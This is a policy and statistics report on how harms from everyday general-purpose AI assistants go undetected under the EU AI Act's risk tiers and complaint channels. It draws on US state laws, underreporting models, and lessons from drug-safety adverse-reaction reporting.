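# Detecting harm from everyday general-purpose AI outside the high-risk categories

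## Which AI systems escape close oversight, and how complaints are meant to catch their harms

General-purpose AI is an AI model or product, such as a chat assistant, that people can use for many tasks its maker did not specify. Suppose the owner of a firm with twelve employees has to dismiss one of them. The owner describes the situation to a chat assistant, asks how much notice the law requires and has the assistant write the letter. The assistant answers four weeks, although the employee's years at the firm entitle her to six. The owner signs the letter, and the employee loses two weeks' pay.

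This case is invented but ordinary, and hardly any existing oversight would cover it. The assistant is an unclassified system, meaning an AI system that falls in no category carrying special safety duties. The owner uses it in a low-visibility setting, meaning one where no regulator, auditor or opposing party routinely sees what the AI produced. The employee reads the finished letter, but it arrives on the firm's letterhead with the owner's signature, and the conversation containing the wrong figure stays in the owner's account. Errors in an AI-drafted brief that a lawyer files in court are more likely to be caught, because the other side pays somebody to check the citations.

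The employee's loss is also a diffuse harm, one that is small, delayed or hard to attribute for each person but large in total. If two weeks' pay is €1,000 and 5,000 dismissed employees lost that amount in a year because of the same wrong answer, the total would be €5 million. Quite possibly, none of them would know that others had lost money the same way.

That leaves complaint-driven oversight, which starts when an affected person or a third party reports a problem after the event. To complain about the assistant, the employee would have to discover that her notice was too short, and then that an AI system had supplied the figure.

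### The EU AI Act's tiers

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the most developed attempt to decide in advance which AI systems need closer supervision. The European Parliament and Council amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The consolidated text dates from 27 July 2026, and older commentary often gives dates that are now out of date.

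The European Commission distinguishes four categories of AI system in its published answers to questions about the Act. Article 5 bans some practices outright, such as inferring employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems are lawful but subject to heavy duties. A system can qualify as high-risk under Article 6 because it is a safety component of a product, or itself a product, that EU product law already requires to undergo outside assessment, or because its intended use appears in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Transparency-risk systems, such as chatbots and deepfake generators, are subject to disclosure duties. All other systems count as minimal or no risk. When the Commission prepared its original proposal, an estimated 85% of AI systems were expected to fall into this last category, regardless of how much each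 was used.

A chat assistant belongs to the transparency category. Its provider must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine and that generated content carries a machine-readable mark. Neither duty concerns whether the assistant's answer of four weeks was right, so for finding harm, a chat assistant is no better supervised than a minimal-risk system. Both are unclassified systems in the sense used here.

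Employment is on the Annex III list, but writing a dismissal letter does not make the assistant high-risk, because the Act looks to a system's intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this means the purpose the provider gives in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The maker of a general assistant does not give such a specific purpose. If the owner had asked the assistant to choose whom to dismiss, the position might be different, because under Article 25 a firm that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use can itself become the provider of a high-risk system. Few firms of twelve people will know that, and nobody outside the firm is in a position to notice the new use. Even a tool that a vendor sells for personnel work can escape the high-risk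 category, since Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk, provided they do not profile people.

The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, the trained components on which assistants and other systems run. Article 53 requires all providers of these models to produce documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the model, and track and report serious incidents. The incident-reporting duty applies only to these providers, although the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lists it as if it bound every model provider.

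| Category | Main duties | Applies in December 2026? | Duty to look for harm after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Art. 5) | Do not market or use | Yes; bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material began on 2 December 2026 | Only as part of the new image bans: safeguards must correct observed or reported misuse |
| High-risk systems (Art. 6) | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight | No: from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (products) | Monitoring (Art. 72) and serious-incident reports (Art. 73) |
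| Transparency-risk systems (Art. 50) | Disclose the AI, mark generated content | Yes, since 2 August 2026; existing generators had until 2 December 2026 to add marks | None |
| All other systems | Support for staff's AI literacy (Art. 4) | Yes | None |
| General-purpose models (Art. 53) | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | Yes, since August 2025; models from before then have until August 2027 | None |
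| Models with systemic risk (Art. 55) | Evaluation, risk mitigation, cybersecurity | Yes, on the same dates | Tracking and reporting of serious incidents |

Article 72 imposes the strongest duty in the right-hand column. The provider of a high-risk system must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, without waiting for a complaint. Article 73 requires the provider to report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The deadline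 is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that is widespread across Member States.

The Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III but not Articles 72 and 73, so both articles have applied since 2 August 2026. However, one of the postponed sections contains Article 6, which defines high-risk systems. On a plain reading, Articles 72 and 73 currently bind nobody, because no system can yet meet that definition. Once Article 6 applies, Article 111 will still exempt most systems already on the market until their design changes significantly.

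Article 55 is therefore the only general duty in force that requires a company to keep track of harm from a chat assistant. The duty is significant because the best-known assistants run on models in the systemic-risk class. Two weeks' missing pay still falls far short of serious harm to property. If the assistant had encouraged the owner to dismiss the employee for being pregnant, the breach of EU equality law might count as a serious incident, but the model's provider would first have to learn of it. The provider has the conversation but cannot see what the owner did afterwards.

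### What a person may complain about

Article 85 gives any natural or legal person the right to complain. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the text from the consolidated version. A complainant need not be the victim, so the employee could complain, and so could her union or a journalist.

The complainant needs "grounds to consider that there has been an infringement" of the Act. These grounds must be reasonable but don't require proof, and they must concern an infringement, not just harm. The assistant's provider got the notice period wrong, but the Act's accuracy requirement applies only to high-risk systems. Article 50 does not help, because the owner knew that the assistant was a machine. Article 5 requires significant harm as well as either manipulation or the exploitation of a vulnerability. The firm, as the deployer (the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system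 in its work), owes its staff some support for AI literacy under Article 4. But the Omnibus softened that duty, as Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes, and no employer has to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The employee therefore has a good claim against the firm under employment law, but most likely has no grounds for a complaint under the AI Act.

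More serious harms are easier to complain about. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, where the effect is to distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the provider did not intend that effect. A parent whose child came to harm after months of conversation with an assistant could at least frame a complaint in those terms. Diffuse harm is not covered, because the harm must be significant.

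The complaint goes to the relevant market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI products. The authority must take it into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures. Article 85 sets no deadline and gives the complainant no right to a decision. The employee can still pursue other remedies, such as suing her employer.

She may never suspect the assistant. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision about them, but only where the decision rests on the output of an Annex III high-risk system. Article 50 protects the person who talks to the chatbot, here the owner. Its disclosure rule for AI-written text applies only to text published to inform the public. The machine-readable mark might survive in the letter's file, but someone would need a reason to check for it.

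It is reasonable to limit complaints to infringements. An authority that took every grievance about a wrong answer would be overwhelmed, and employment, consumer and data protection law already give people ways to recover their losses. The main drawback is that information is lost. The tribunal that awards the employee her two weeks' pay has no reason to ask where the figure of four weeks came from, and no duty to tell anyone if it finds out.

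### Powers over systems that present a risk

Article 79 covers any AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, whatever its category, so at first it seems to avoid the problem. A national authority must evaluate a system once it has sufficient reason to think the system presents such a risk. That reason could come from a complaint or a newspaper report.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 79* page directs the authority to evaluate the system's compliance with the Act. The authority must find non-compliance before it can order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days. This is difficult when the Act places almost no duties on a system, because there is almost nothing it could breach. When an authority notifies other countries of a national restriction, it must indicate whether the breach involves a prohibited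 practice, a failed high-risk requirement, a defect in the technical standards, or Article 50. A recital of the Act, available through SpringLex, likewise applies the procedure to high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that break the transparency rules.

Article 82 of the Act lets an authority order measures against an AI system that complies with the rules and is still dangerous, but only if the system is classified as high-risk. Neither of the two articles covers a system outside the high-risk categories that complies and still injures people.

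An authority could also argue that the EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, gives it power over harmful but compliant assistants. Article 74 applies that regulation to every AI system within the Act's scope. Article 16 of the regulation requires measures against products liable to compromise users' health or safety, and lists these separately from products that break the rules. However, this reading would make Article 82 largely redundant, and the recital supports the opposite reading. Even if the argument succeeded, "health or safety" would not cover unpaid wages.

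Article 80 deals with misclassification. When a provider decides that its Annex III system is exempt under Article 6(3), it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. An authority with sufficient reason to doubt the exemption must examine it, and if the system is found to be high-risk, the provider must bring it into compliance. A provider that misclassified the system to avoid the requirements faces a fine. Authorities can work through the database, so they can use this power without a complaint. However, the power depends on Article 6, so it has little to apply to before December 2027. It also doesn't cover a general chat assistant, whose provider never claimed an exemption because the assistant was never listed in Annex III.

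Under Article 7, the Commission may add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas. It must consider, among other things, harm that a use has already caused, as shown for example by "reports or documented allegations submitted to national competent authorities". But the Act gives people few grounds to file such reports about uses that are not already high-risk.

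### Where a complaint goes

Since the Omnibus, where a complaint goes depends largely on who built the AI system and who built its underlying model. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has exclusive competence over systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI systems that form part of the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. National authorities supervise all other systems, along with some that would otherwise fall to the AI Office, such as those used in critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. A complaint about a leading AI company's own chat assistant therefore goes to the AI Office. If a software vendor had built a letter-writing tool on the same company's model, the complaint would go to a national authority, as would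 a complaint about the employer's conduct as deployer.

The AI Office takes complaints about the cases it handles through a web form, the AI Act Complaint Tool. The European Commission asks complainants to name the country where the incident occurred and to describe the alleged infringement in detail, in any official EU language. They must also identify themselves. Complainants receive a reference number, and the Office tells them if the matter is outside its remit. It may then pass the complaint to a national authority, but only with the complainant's consent. The form does not cover breaches of other EU laws or of national law, which is a second reason it could not be used for the dismissal letter.

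Complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55 go through a separate channel, open only to downstream providers, meaning companies that build AI systems on somebody else's model. A person harmed by an assistant therefore has no form for alleging that the model's provider failed to track serious incidents, even though that is the only general tracking duty now in force. There is also an anonymous channel, but it serves people with a professional connection to the providers, according to a comparison of the three channels by the trade publication PPC Land. PPC Land also notes that the Commission keeps files from the downstream channel for ten years after closing them, and that the company complained about can obtain access. This may deter a small firm that depends on its model supplier from complaining.

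Member States have been slow to set up national authorities. One version of the list of contact points on the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page named a body in only eight of the 27 Member States, and three of those bodies were provisional. The list has probably grown since. The Omnibus gives the delay in setting up national authorities as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission's page describes complaints from individuals as "an essential contribution to an effective enforcement of the AI Act", but individuals mostly cannot see the AI involved, so this is a lot to expect of them.

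The new Article 75a lets the AI Office use its investigative powers on its own initiative, without waiting for a complaint. It can order a company to give access to an AI system and to retain any data the Office deems necessary for judging compliance. In principle, that data could include records of how people use an assistant. But the purpose is again to check compliance with the Act, so a harmful pattern that broke no rule would be a weak basis for such an order.

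### California and New York

The two best-known American state laws on advanced AI cover much larger events. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They also include loss of control over a model, or tampering with its weights (the numbers that encode what it learned), that causes death or injury. Members of the public can also report, but only incidents of this kind. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which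 takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets similar rules for large developers but gives them 72 hours to report. If 5,000 people each lost two weeks' pay, neither law would count it as a reportable incident, because the losses would not come from a single incident and would be far below the threshold.

Another California statute, SB 243, comes closer to everyday use. Signed in October 2025, it covers companion chatbots, which it defines by their capacity to meet a user's social needs. From July 2027, their operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services. The figure will come from the operators' own records and will not depend on complaints, but it covers only one kind of harm and does not show what happened to users after the referral.

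## What can be inferred from reports when most harm goes unreported

Suppose that some of the employees who lost pay because of the assistant's wrong answer complained to an authority that accepted such complaints, and that it received 12 in the first year and 24 in the second. The assistant could have become twice as harmful, which is the obvious reading, but it could equally have become safer.

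### One count, three unknowns

The number of reports that an authority can expect is a product:

reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance that somebody reports a harm

Exposure is the amount of use, or the number of people, that could have led to the harm. Here it might be the number of questions employers ask the assistant about notice periods. The authority sees only the product of the three unknowns, so it cannot work out each one from the number of reports alone. The table uses invented figures to show five ways reports could double.

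| What changed | Questions | Harms per 1,000 questions | Chance of a report | Harms | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 1 | 0.12% | 10,000 | 12 |
| More use | 20 million | 1 | 0.12% | 20,000 | 24 |
| A worse assistant | 10 million | 2 | 0.12% | 20,000 | 24 |
| Readier reporting | 10 million | 1 | 0.24% | 10,000 | 24 |
| A better assistant, used far more | 40 million | 0.5 | 0.12% | 20,000 | 24 |
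| A better assistant, in the news | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.48% | 5,000 | 24 |

In the last row, complaints have doubled while the number of people harmed has halved, so an authority that restricted the assistant because of the complaints would be acting against an improving product.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same three factors behind counts of AI incidents. Its authors could calculate a rate for self-driving cars because California records the miles those cars drive. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), there is no public record of exposure for most AI harms.

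Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm from exposure in conversations where American users seek a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that the number of conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or behavior, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total number of support-seeking conversations tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60% to about a third. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public database of AI-related harms compiled mostly from news reports, rose from two to 12. Anyone reading only the database would have thought that chatbots were getting much worse. The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other company's chatbots. After allowing for uncertainty, the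 researchers gave only a 59% probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had not.

If the chance that a harm gets reported stays constant, it cancels out when two years are compared, which is why Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers. But that chance can change a lot. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) examines reports about rofecoxib, a painkiller whose maker withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The World Health Organization's database held 2,422 reports of heart attacks in people taking the drug. In 93% of them, the heart attack happened before the withdrawal but the report arrived afterwards. New reports surged in 2006 and again in 2008. The researchers attribute this to publicity and suggest that lawsuits may have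 contributed.

Comparisons between products have the same weakness. Tubert-Bitter, Begaud and colleagues, in *Comparing the toxicity of two drugs in the framework of spontaneous reporting*, warn against comparing report counts for two drugs when underreporting may differ between them, even if both are prescribed equally often. Similarly, an AI assistant used by lawyers could draw more complaints than a more harmful one used by teenagers if lawyers are more likely to complain.

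### From a harm to a report

A harm is reported only if several things happen in turn, so the chance of a report is the product of the chances of each step. In the table below, each chance applies only to harms that passed the previous step. The values are illustrative, not measured.

| Step | In the dismissal case | Chance | Left of 10,000 harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the harm | The employee finds out that her notice was too short | 0.2 | 2,000 |
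| Attributing it to AI | She learns that an assistant supplied the figure | 0.3 | 600 |
| Knowing a channel | She knows where to complain about AI | 0.2 | 120 |
| Bothering to use it | She thinks the form worth her time | 0.2 | 24 |
| Being in scope | The authority can accept the complaint | 0.5 | 12 |

None of these chances is extremely low, yet only 12 of the 10,000 harms produce a usable report. The underreporting rate, the share of real cases that never reach the reporting system, is therefore 99.88%. For serious drug reactions, where the patient at least knows which medicine she took, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* cites an estimated underreporting rate above 90%.

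A publicity campaign that told everybody where to complain would raise the number of reports from 12 to 60. If all of the last four steps worked perfectly, there would be 2,000 reports. No complaint form could collect more, because the other 8,000 people never notice their loss.

Where the 12 reports go also matters. If the AI Office received them all, the third would arrive after about three months on average, by which time some 2,500 people would have lost pay. Complaints about other vendors' letter-writing tools would go to national authorities instead. Spread evenly over 27 authorities, 12 reports come to 0.44 each. If reports arrive independently, the number at each authority follows a Poisson distribution, which gives a 64% chance of receiving none and about a 1% chance of receiving three or more. There is about a one-in-four chance that at least one of the 27 receives three or more.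 Countries differ in size, however, and an authority that received a fifth of all reports would have a 43% chance of receiving at least three. Its staff would still have to recognise that the complaints, perhaps about three different products, described the same error.

### Rare harms and common misfortunes

For some harms, a dozen reports would be a lot. In 2009 Sweden and Finland vaccinated much of their population against swine flu with a vaccine called Pandemrix. The vaccine was then suspected of causing narcolepsy, a rare sleep disorder, in children and adolescents. Caster, Norén and Edwards (2014), in *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports*, counted the reports the authorities had received from these age groups by mid-August 2010. Finland had one and Sweden had six. Epidemiological studies later found 46 cases among 688,566 vaccinated young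 people in Finland and 126 among about a million in Sweden.

A few reports can be evidence of harm when almost none would otherwise be expected. Two invented examples, each involving a million users of an assistant, show the difference this makes. In the first, the assistant causes 50 extra cases a year of a distinctive illness that normally strikes one person in a million annually. If 5% of cases are reported, the authority receives two or three reports in a year instead of one every 20 years. In the second, employers underpay the notice pay of 20,000 users each year for reasons unrelated to AI, and the assistant adds 400 more cases. If 0.5% of cases lead to a complaint, the authority receives 102 complaints instead of 100. Chance alone typically moves a count of 100 up or down by about ten, the square root of the count, so the authority can't detect the assistant's effect from the complaints,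 even though it harmed eight times as many people as in the first example.

For a 2% rise to exceed twice the random variation, the authority would need about 10,000 complaints a year. Even then, people's readiness to complain would have to stay constant to well within 2%. If victims knew which losses came from the assistant, the authority could separate complaints that named it from those about ordinary payroll mistakes. Failing to attribute a harm to AI therefore removes most of the reports and mixes the rest with complaints about something else.

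In drug safety, Tubert, Bégaud and colleagues (1992), in *Power and weakness of spontaneous reporting*, modelled the chance of discovering a new drug reaction from voluntary reports. That chance depends on the reporting rate, the number of patients treated, how much the drug multiplies the risk, and how common the event is without the drug. Heart attacks are common, which is probably one reason the signal for rofecoxib appeared so late in these reports. Patadia and colleagues found a raised risk in European health records from the third quarter of 2000, but the reports did not cross the usual threshold for a signal until the last quarter of 2004. The analysis was done with hindsight and did not correct for other differences between patients, so the four-year gap may overstate the advantage of health records.

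Reports can also put limits on a risk. Caster and colleagues divide the number of reports of a harm by the number of exposures to get a lower limit, since underreporting can only make this figure too low. For an upper limit, they divide the reports of the harm by all reports about the product. The upper limit holds if exposures lead to at most one adverse episode each on average, and if people report this harm at least as readily as the product's other harms. For Finland, the limits are about 1.5 and 5,600 cases per million people vaccinated. The epidemiological figure of 67 per million lies between them, but the upper limit is almost 4,000 times the lower one.

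An assistant's provider could calculate the lower limit if it knew how many relevant conversations took place. The upper limit is less reliable for diffuse harm. Users notice an offensive answer at once but may never discover that the assistant gave them the wrong notice period, so the second condition fails for the harms that are hardest to find.

### Testing whether a group is over-represented

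Comparing groups within a single set of reports avoids part of the problem, because anything that reduces every group's reporting by the same proportion cancels out. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) builds a statistical test on this idea. The test compares a group's share of the reports, μ, with its share of the reference population, μ⁰ (everybody who used the system and could have reported). Whoever runs the database picks a factor β greater than 1 and tests whether μ is larger than β × μ⁰. With β = 1.75, a group that makes up 10% of the reference population would have to account for more than 17.5% of reports.

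A group may be over-represented because it suffers more harm or because it reports more readily. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, as the probability that a person files a report divided by the probability that a person suffers the harm. Mistaken reports count in the numerator. The same ratio within the group is ρ_G. The group's relative risk, RR, is its probability of harm divided by that of the whole population. Bayes' rule then gives

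μ / μ⁰ = RR × (ρ_G / ρ)

If the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the population's, and its over-representation is at least β, it follows that

RR ≥ β / b

With b = 1.25 and β = 1.75, the relative risk is at least 1.4, so the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than average. If b is as large as β, over-representation does not imply extra risk.

A second result gives a lower bound on the group's absolute rate of harm. It requires assuming that harmed members of the group report at T times the population's average reporting rate, and unharmed members at F times that rate. If T is larger than F, the rate of harm is at least (β − F) / (T − F). For example, if β = 1.5, T = 2 and F = 1, at least half the group has suffered the harm.

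Reports arrive one at a time, and an authority would want to check after each one, but repeated checking raises the chance of a false alarm. One version of the test handles this with imaginary bets. Each group starts with a stake of 1, which grows when a report comes from that group and shrinks when one comes from outside it. If the group is not over-represented by the factor β, its stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 290 is at most 1 in 290. If a group is flagged when its stake reaches 290, the chance of any false alarm across 29 groups is therefore at most 10%, however often the authority checks. Another version, the sequential Z-test, counts each group's reports and flags the group when the count exceeds the permitted number by a margin for random variation. It has a strict form and an approximate form, which is reliable only after many reports.

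Dai and colleagues replayed 2021 US reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and took the reference population from government vaccination data. The table shows when each test would have flagged the two groups of interest at β = 2.

| Test | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Z-test | 34 reports (22 February) | 256 reports (10 May) |
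| Betting test | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| Strict Z-test | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |

The test identified young men as the group most affected by myocarditis before published studies confirmed it. This is impressive for so few reports, but the researchers already knew which condition to look for. In early 2021, an authority could have learned to look for myocarditis from doctors' case studies. The test would then have shown who was most at risk, which is easier than discovering an unsuspected harm.

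Their second trial used 2019 data on about 183,000 American mortgage applicants in 115 groups by race, sex and age. It counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them under three assumptions: applicants with healthy finances report most often, every refused applicant reports, or applicants with poor finances report most often. At β = 1.2, the betting test needed on average 638 reports to flag a first group under the first assumption, 519 under the second and 403 under the third. The flagged groups' true relative risks averaged between 1.65 and 1.70. At β = 1.8, the test needed between about 4,600 and 16,400 reports.

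These simulations also show how the method can mislead. When applicants with poor finances reported most, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average. At β = 1.6, the approximate Z-test then flagged groups after 271 reports on average, but their true relative risk averaged only 1.05. The bound still held, because 1.6 / 2.7 gives a minimum relative risk of about 0.6, which does not show elevated risk. But someone who had assumed that b was 1.25 would have concluded that the relative risk was at least 1.28.

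A general-purpose assistant meets the test's conditions only in part. The reports must concern one identified system, which a provider could ensure by using its own complaint form. The reference population is harder to establish. Vaccination programmes record who received a dose. A provider may know the country or age of its account holders, but the dismissed employee has no account, and nobody knows how many women over 50, for example, received a dismissal letter drafted by an assistant. If a group's assumed share of the reference population is half its true share, the ratio of its share of reports to its share of the population will appear twice as high as it is.

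Groups can also consist of products or conversations instead of types of people. Dai and colleagues mention batches of a medicine. The equivalent here would be versions of a model, or subjects and languages of conversation, whose shares a provider could calculate from its own data. Comparing subjects would be risky, because faulty computer code often fails at once, while bad employment advice can go unnoticed for years. Complaints could therefore under-represent employment conversations even if those conversations did more harm. Comparing two versions of a model on the same subject is more promising, because users of both should be about equally likely to notice a mistake.

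The test would still miss a harm that falls evenly on every group, however large, because the groups' shares of reports would not change. It also needs enough reports. If only 0.12% of harms led to one, as in the chain above, the 61 reports that the betting test needed for young men would correspond to about 51,000 harms.

### Estimating reporting rates from duplicates

The bound depends on b, which cannot be determined from the reports. For some public problems, though, repeated reports of the same event can be used to measure how reporting differs between groups. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, did this with residents' requests to city services in New York and Chicago. A neighbourhood with few reports of fallen trees may have few fallen trees, or its residents may seldom report them. Liu and colleagues prove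 that these two explanations cannot be told apart without information on duplicate reports.

The method uses the first report only to establish that the problem exists, then counts further reports until the city inspects or repairs it, or until a fixed period ends. The estimated reporting rate is the total number of further reports divided by the total time observed. Suppose three fallen trees receive two, one and no further reports over 10, 20 and 30 days respectively. That makes three reports in 60 days, or 0.05 a day, so the first report of a fallen tree takes 20 days on average. The count excludes the first report because trees that nobody reports never enter the data. Including it would overestimate how quickly residents report problems.

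Using 223,416 requests about street trees in New York, the researchers estimated that a typical hazardous tree went unreported for 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For problems with roots, sewers or pavements, the estimated delays were 111 and 221 days. Reporting rates differed between smaller areas by a factor of up to about three, even for comparable problems. If one group of an assistant's users reported the same harm at three times the average rate, b would be 3, and the group would have to be over-represented more than threefold before anyone could infer a raised risk.

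The researchers could check the method against a tropical storm in August 2020 because they knew when it had knocked down many trees. When they sorted incidents into 30 bins by predicted delay, the average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents the correlation was only 0.20, so the method is much better at comparing places than at estimating when a particular problem occurred.

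Estimating under-reporting from duplicate reports requires independent witnesses and someone who records which reports concern the same event. Liu and colleagues note that the method does not easily handle private incidents such as bed bugs in a flat. Even for street trees, their model put about two-thirds of incidents in a class that never draws a second report. Conversations with an AI assistant are even more private, since usually only one person sees them and nobody else can send a duplicate report.

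A provider could instead treat the wrong answer itself as the incident, and complaints from different victims as repeat reports of it. The researchers suggest a similar use for software bugs. This would show how long errors of a given type tend to go unreported, but not how many people they harm. Ten victims a day who each have a 1% chance of complaining produce reports at the same average rate as 100 victims a day with a 0.1% chance. To distinguish these cases, the provider would need to know how often the assistant gave the wrong answer.

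## What drug-safety reporting catches and misses

Drug regulators also rely on voluntary reports of harm, and have for decades. Hospitals record many of the same harms for their own purposes, so researchers can check how many of the cases in hospital files were reported. Nobody can yet do this for AI assistants. Drugs therefore give the clearest picture of what a mature reporting system catches, although assistants differ from drugs in several ways that affect the comparison.

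### How a reaction becomes a report

Suppose a patient develops a severe rash a week after starting an antibiotic, and her doctor suspects the drug and reports it to the national medicines agency. This is a spontaneous report because someone chose to send it, unlike a case that researchers find by systematic search. The Swiss agency, Swissmedic, asks for at least a patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and a reaction (Weber, Bartel and colleagues, 2026, *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*). The doctor does not have to prove that the antibiotic caused the rash.

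Anyone can send a report to the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, or VAERS. Vaccine makers must report every adverse event they learn of, and health professionals must report certain kinds. According to *Death and Disability Reported with Cases of Vaccine Anaphylaxis*, a VAERS report has fields for the patient's age and sex, the vaccine's manufacturer and lot, the dose's place in the series, and the date and setting of the injection. MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary, supplies codes for the symptoms, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same event. But reporters leave many fields empty. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* puts overall completeness at 30% in the Canadian and US drug databases, 40% in the British one and 51% in the Danish one.

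The mix of reporters can change quickly. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 407,882 German reports and found that the rate rose from 4.1 per 10,000 patients with outpatient prescriptions in 2012 to 12.6 in 2020. Most of the increase came between 2017 and 2018. EU law had begun to require companies to forward reports of non-serious reactions to the European database, with a transition period that ended in November 2017, so the jump does not mean that drugs had become more dangerous. Consumers sent about half of all German reports from 2018 to 2021, and about 87% of those concerned non-serious reactions. The rate for serious reactions stayed close to three per 10,000 until 2020 and then fell slightly.

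### How much goes unreported

The standard estimate of how many adverse drug reactions go unreported comes from Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers searched intensively for reactions in a hospital or general practice, then checked how many had been reported to a local, regional or national system. The median underreporting rate was 94%, with an interquartile range of 82% to 98%.

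Serious reactions were not always better reported. In the general-practice studies that separated them, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. In the 19 studies that looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, it was 85%.

Estimates of how many drug reactions get reported depend on how researchers count the real cases. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a rare, life-threatening reaction, usually to a drug, in which large areas of skin die and peel away, so it is hard to overlook. In *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues found that Canada's reporting programme had received 25 reports of it from 1995 to 2000, and they estimated the real number of cases in two ways. First, 14 of the 22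 burn centres they contacted reported a total of 250 admissions, which would mean that 10% of cases led to a report. Second, they searched national hospital discharge records and found 4,349 admissions under a diagnosis code that covers both toxic epidermal necrolysis and milder skin conditions. They estimated that 15.5% of these, or 674, were the severe reaction, which gives a reporting rate of about 4%.

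The 10% figure is probably too high, because the burn centres' count leaves out patients treated elsewhere. The 4% figure depends on the estimated share of 15.5%, and if the true share were half that, the reporting rate would be about 7%. By either estimate, at least nine in ten cases of this potentially fatal reaction were never reported to the programme.

An Australian hospital seems to have done far better. Graudins, Ly and colleagues (2016), in *More than skin deep*, used hospital codes and databases to find patients with severe skin reactions over about ten years, and judged that a drug was responsible in 81 of them. Aung, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, state that somebody had submitted a report for 71.6% of these 81 patients.

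But those reports went to a committee within the hospital. Goldblatt, Khumra and colleagues make this clear in *Poor reporting and documentation in drug-associated Steven Johnson Syndrome*, where they compare that hospital with their own, whose staff referred 50% of 26 similar cases to the equivalent committee. Canadian doctors had to write to a national programme, so the two countries' figures measure different things. People evidently report more when the report goes to colleagues in their own hospital. Aung and colleagues also cite a study of several Australian hospitals in which staff reported 43.7% of 222 severe allergic reactions to antimicrobial drugs to internal systems.

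Reports can also get lost between the first recipient and the regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five years of records in Ho, a municipality in Ghana. Of more than 1,200 suspected reactions, only 36 had reached the national centre. Nearly all the others, 1,188, had reached the municipal health office, which never forwarded them. Most of the underreporting in Ho was therefore administrative, since the health workers who saw the reactions had recorded them.

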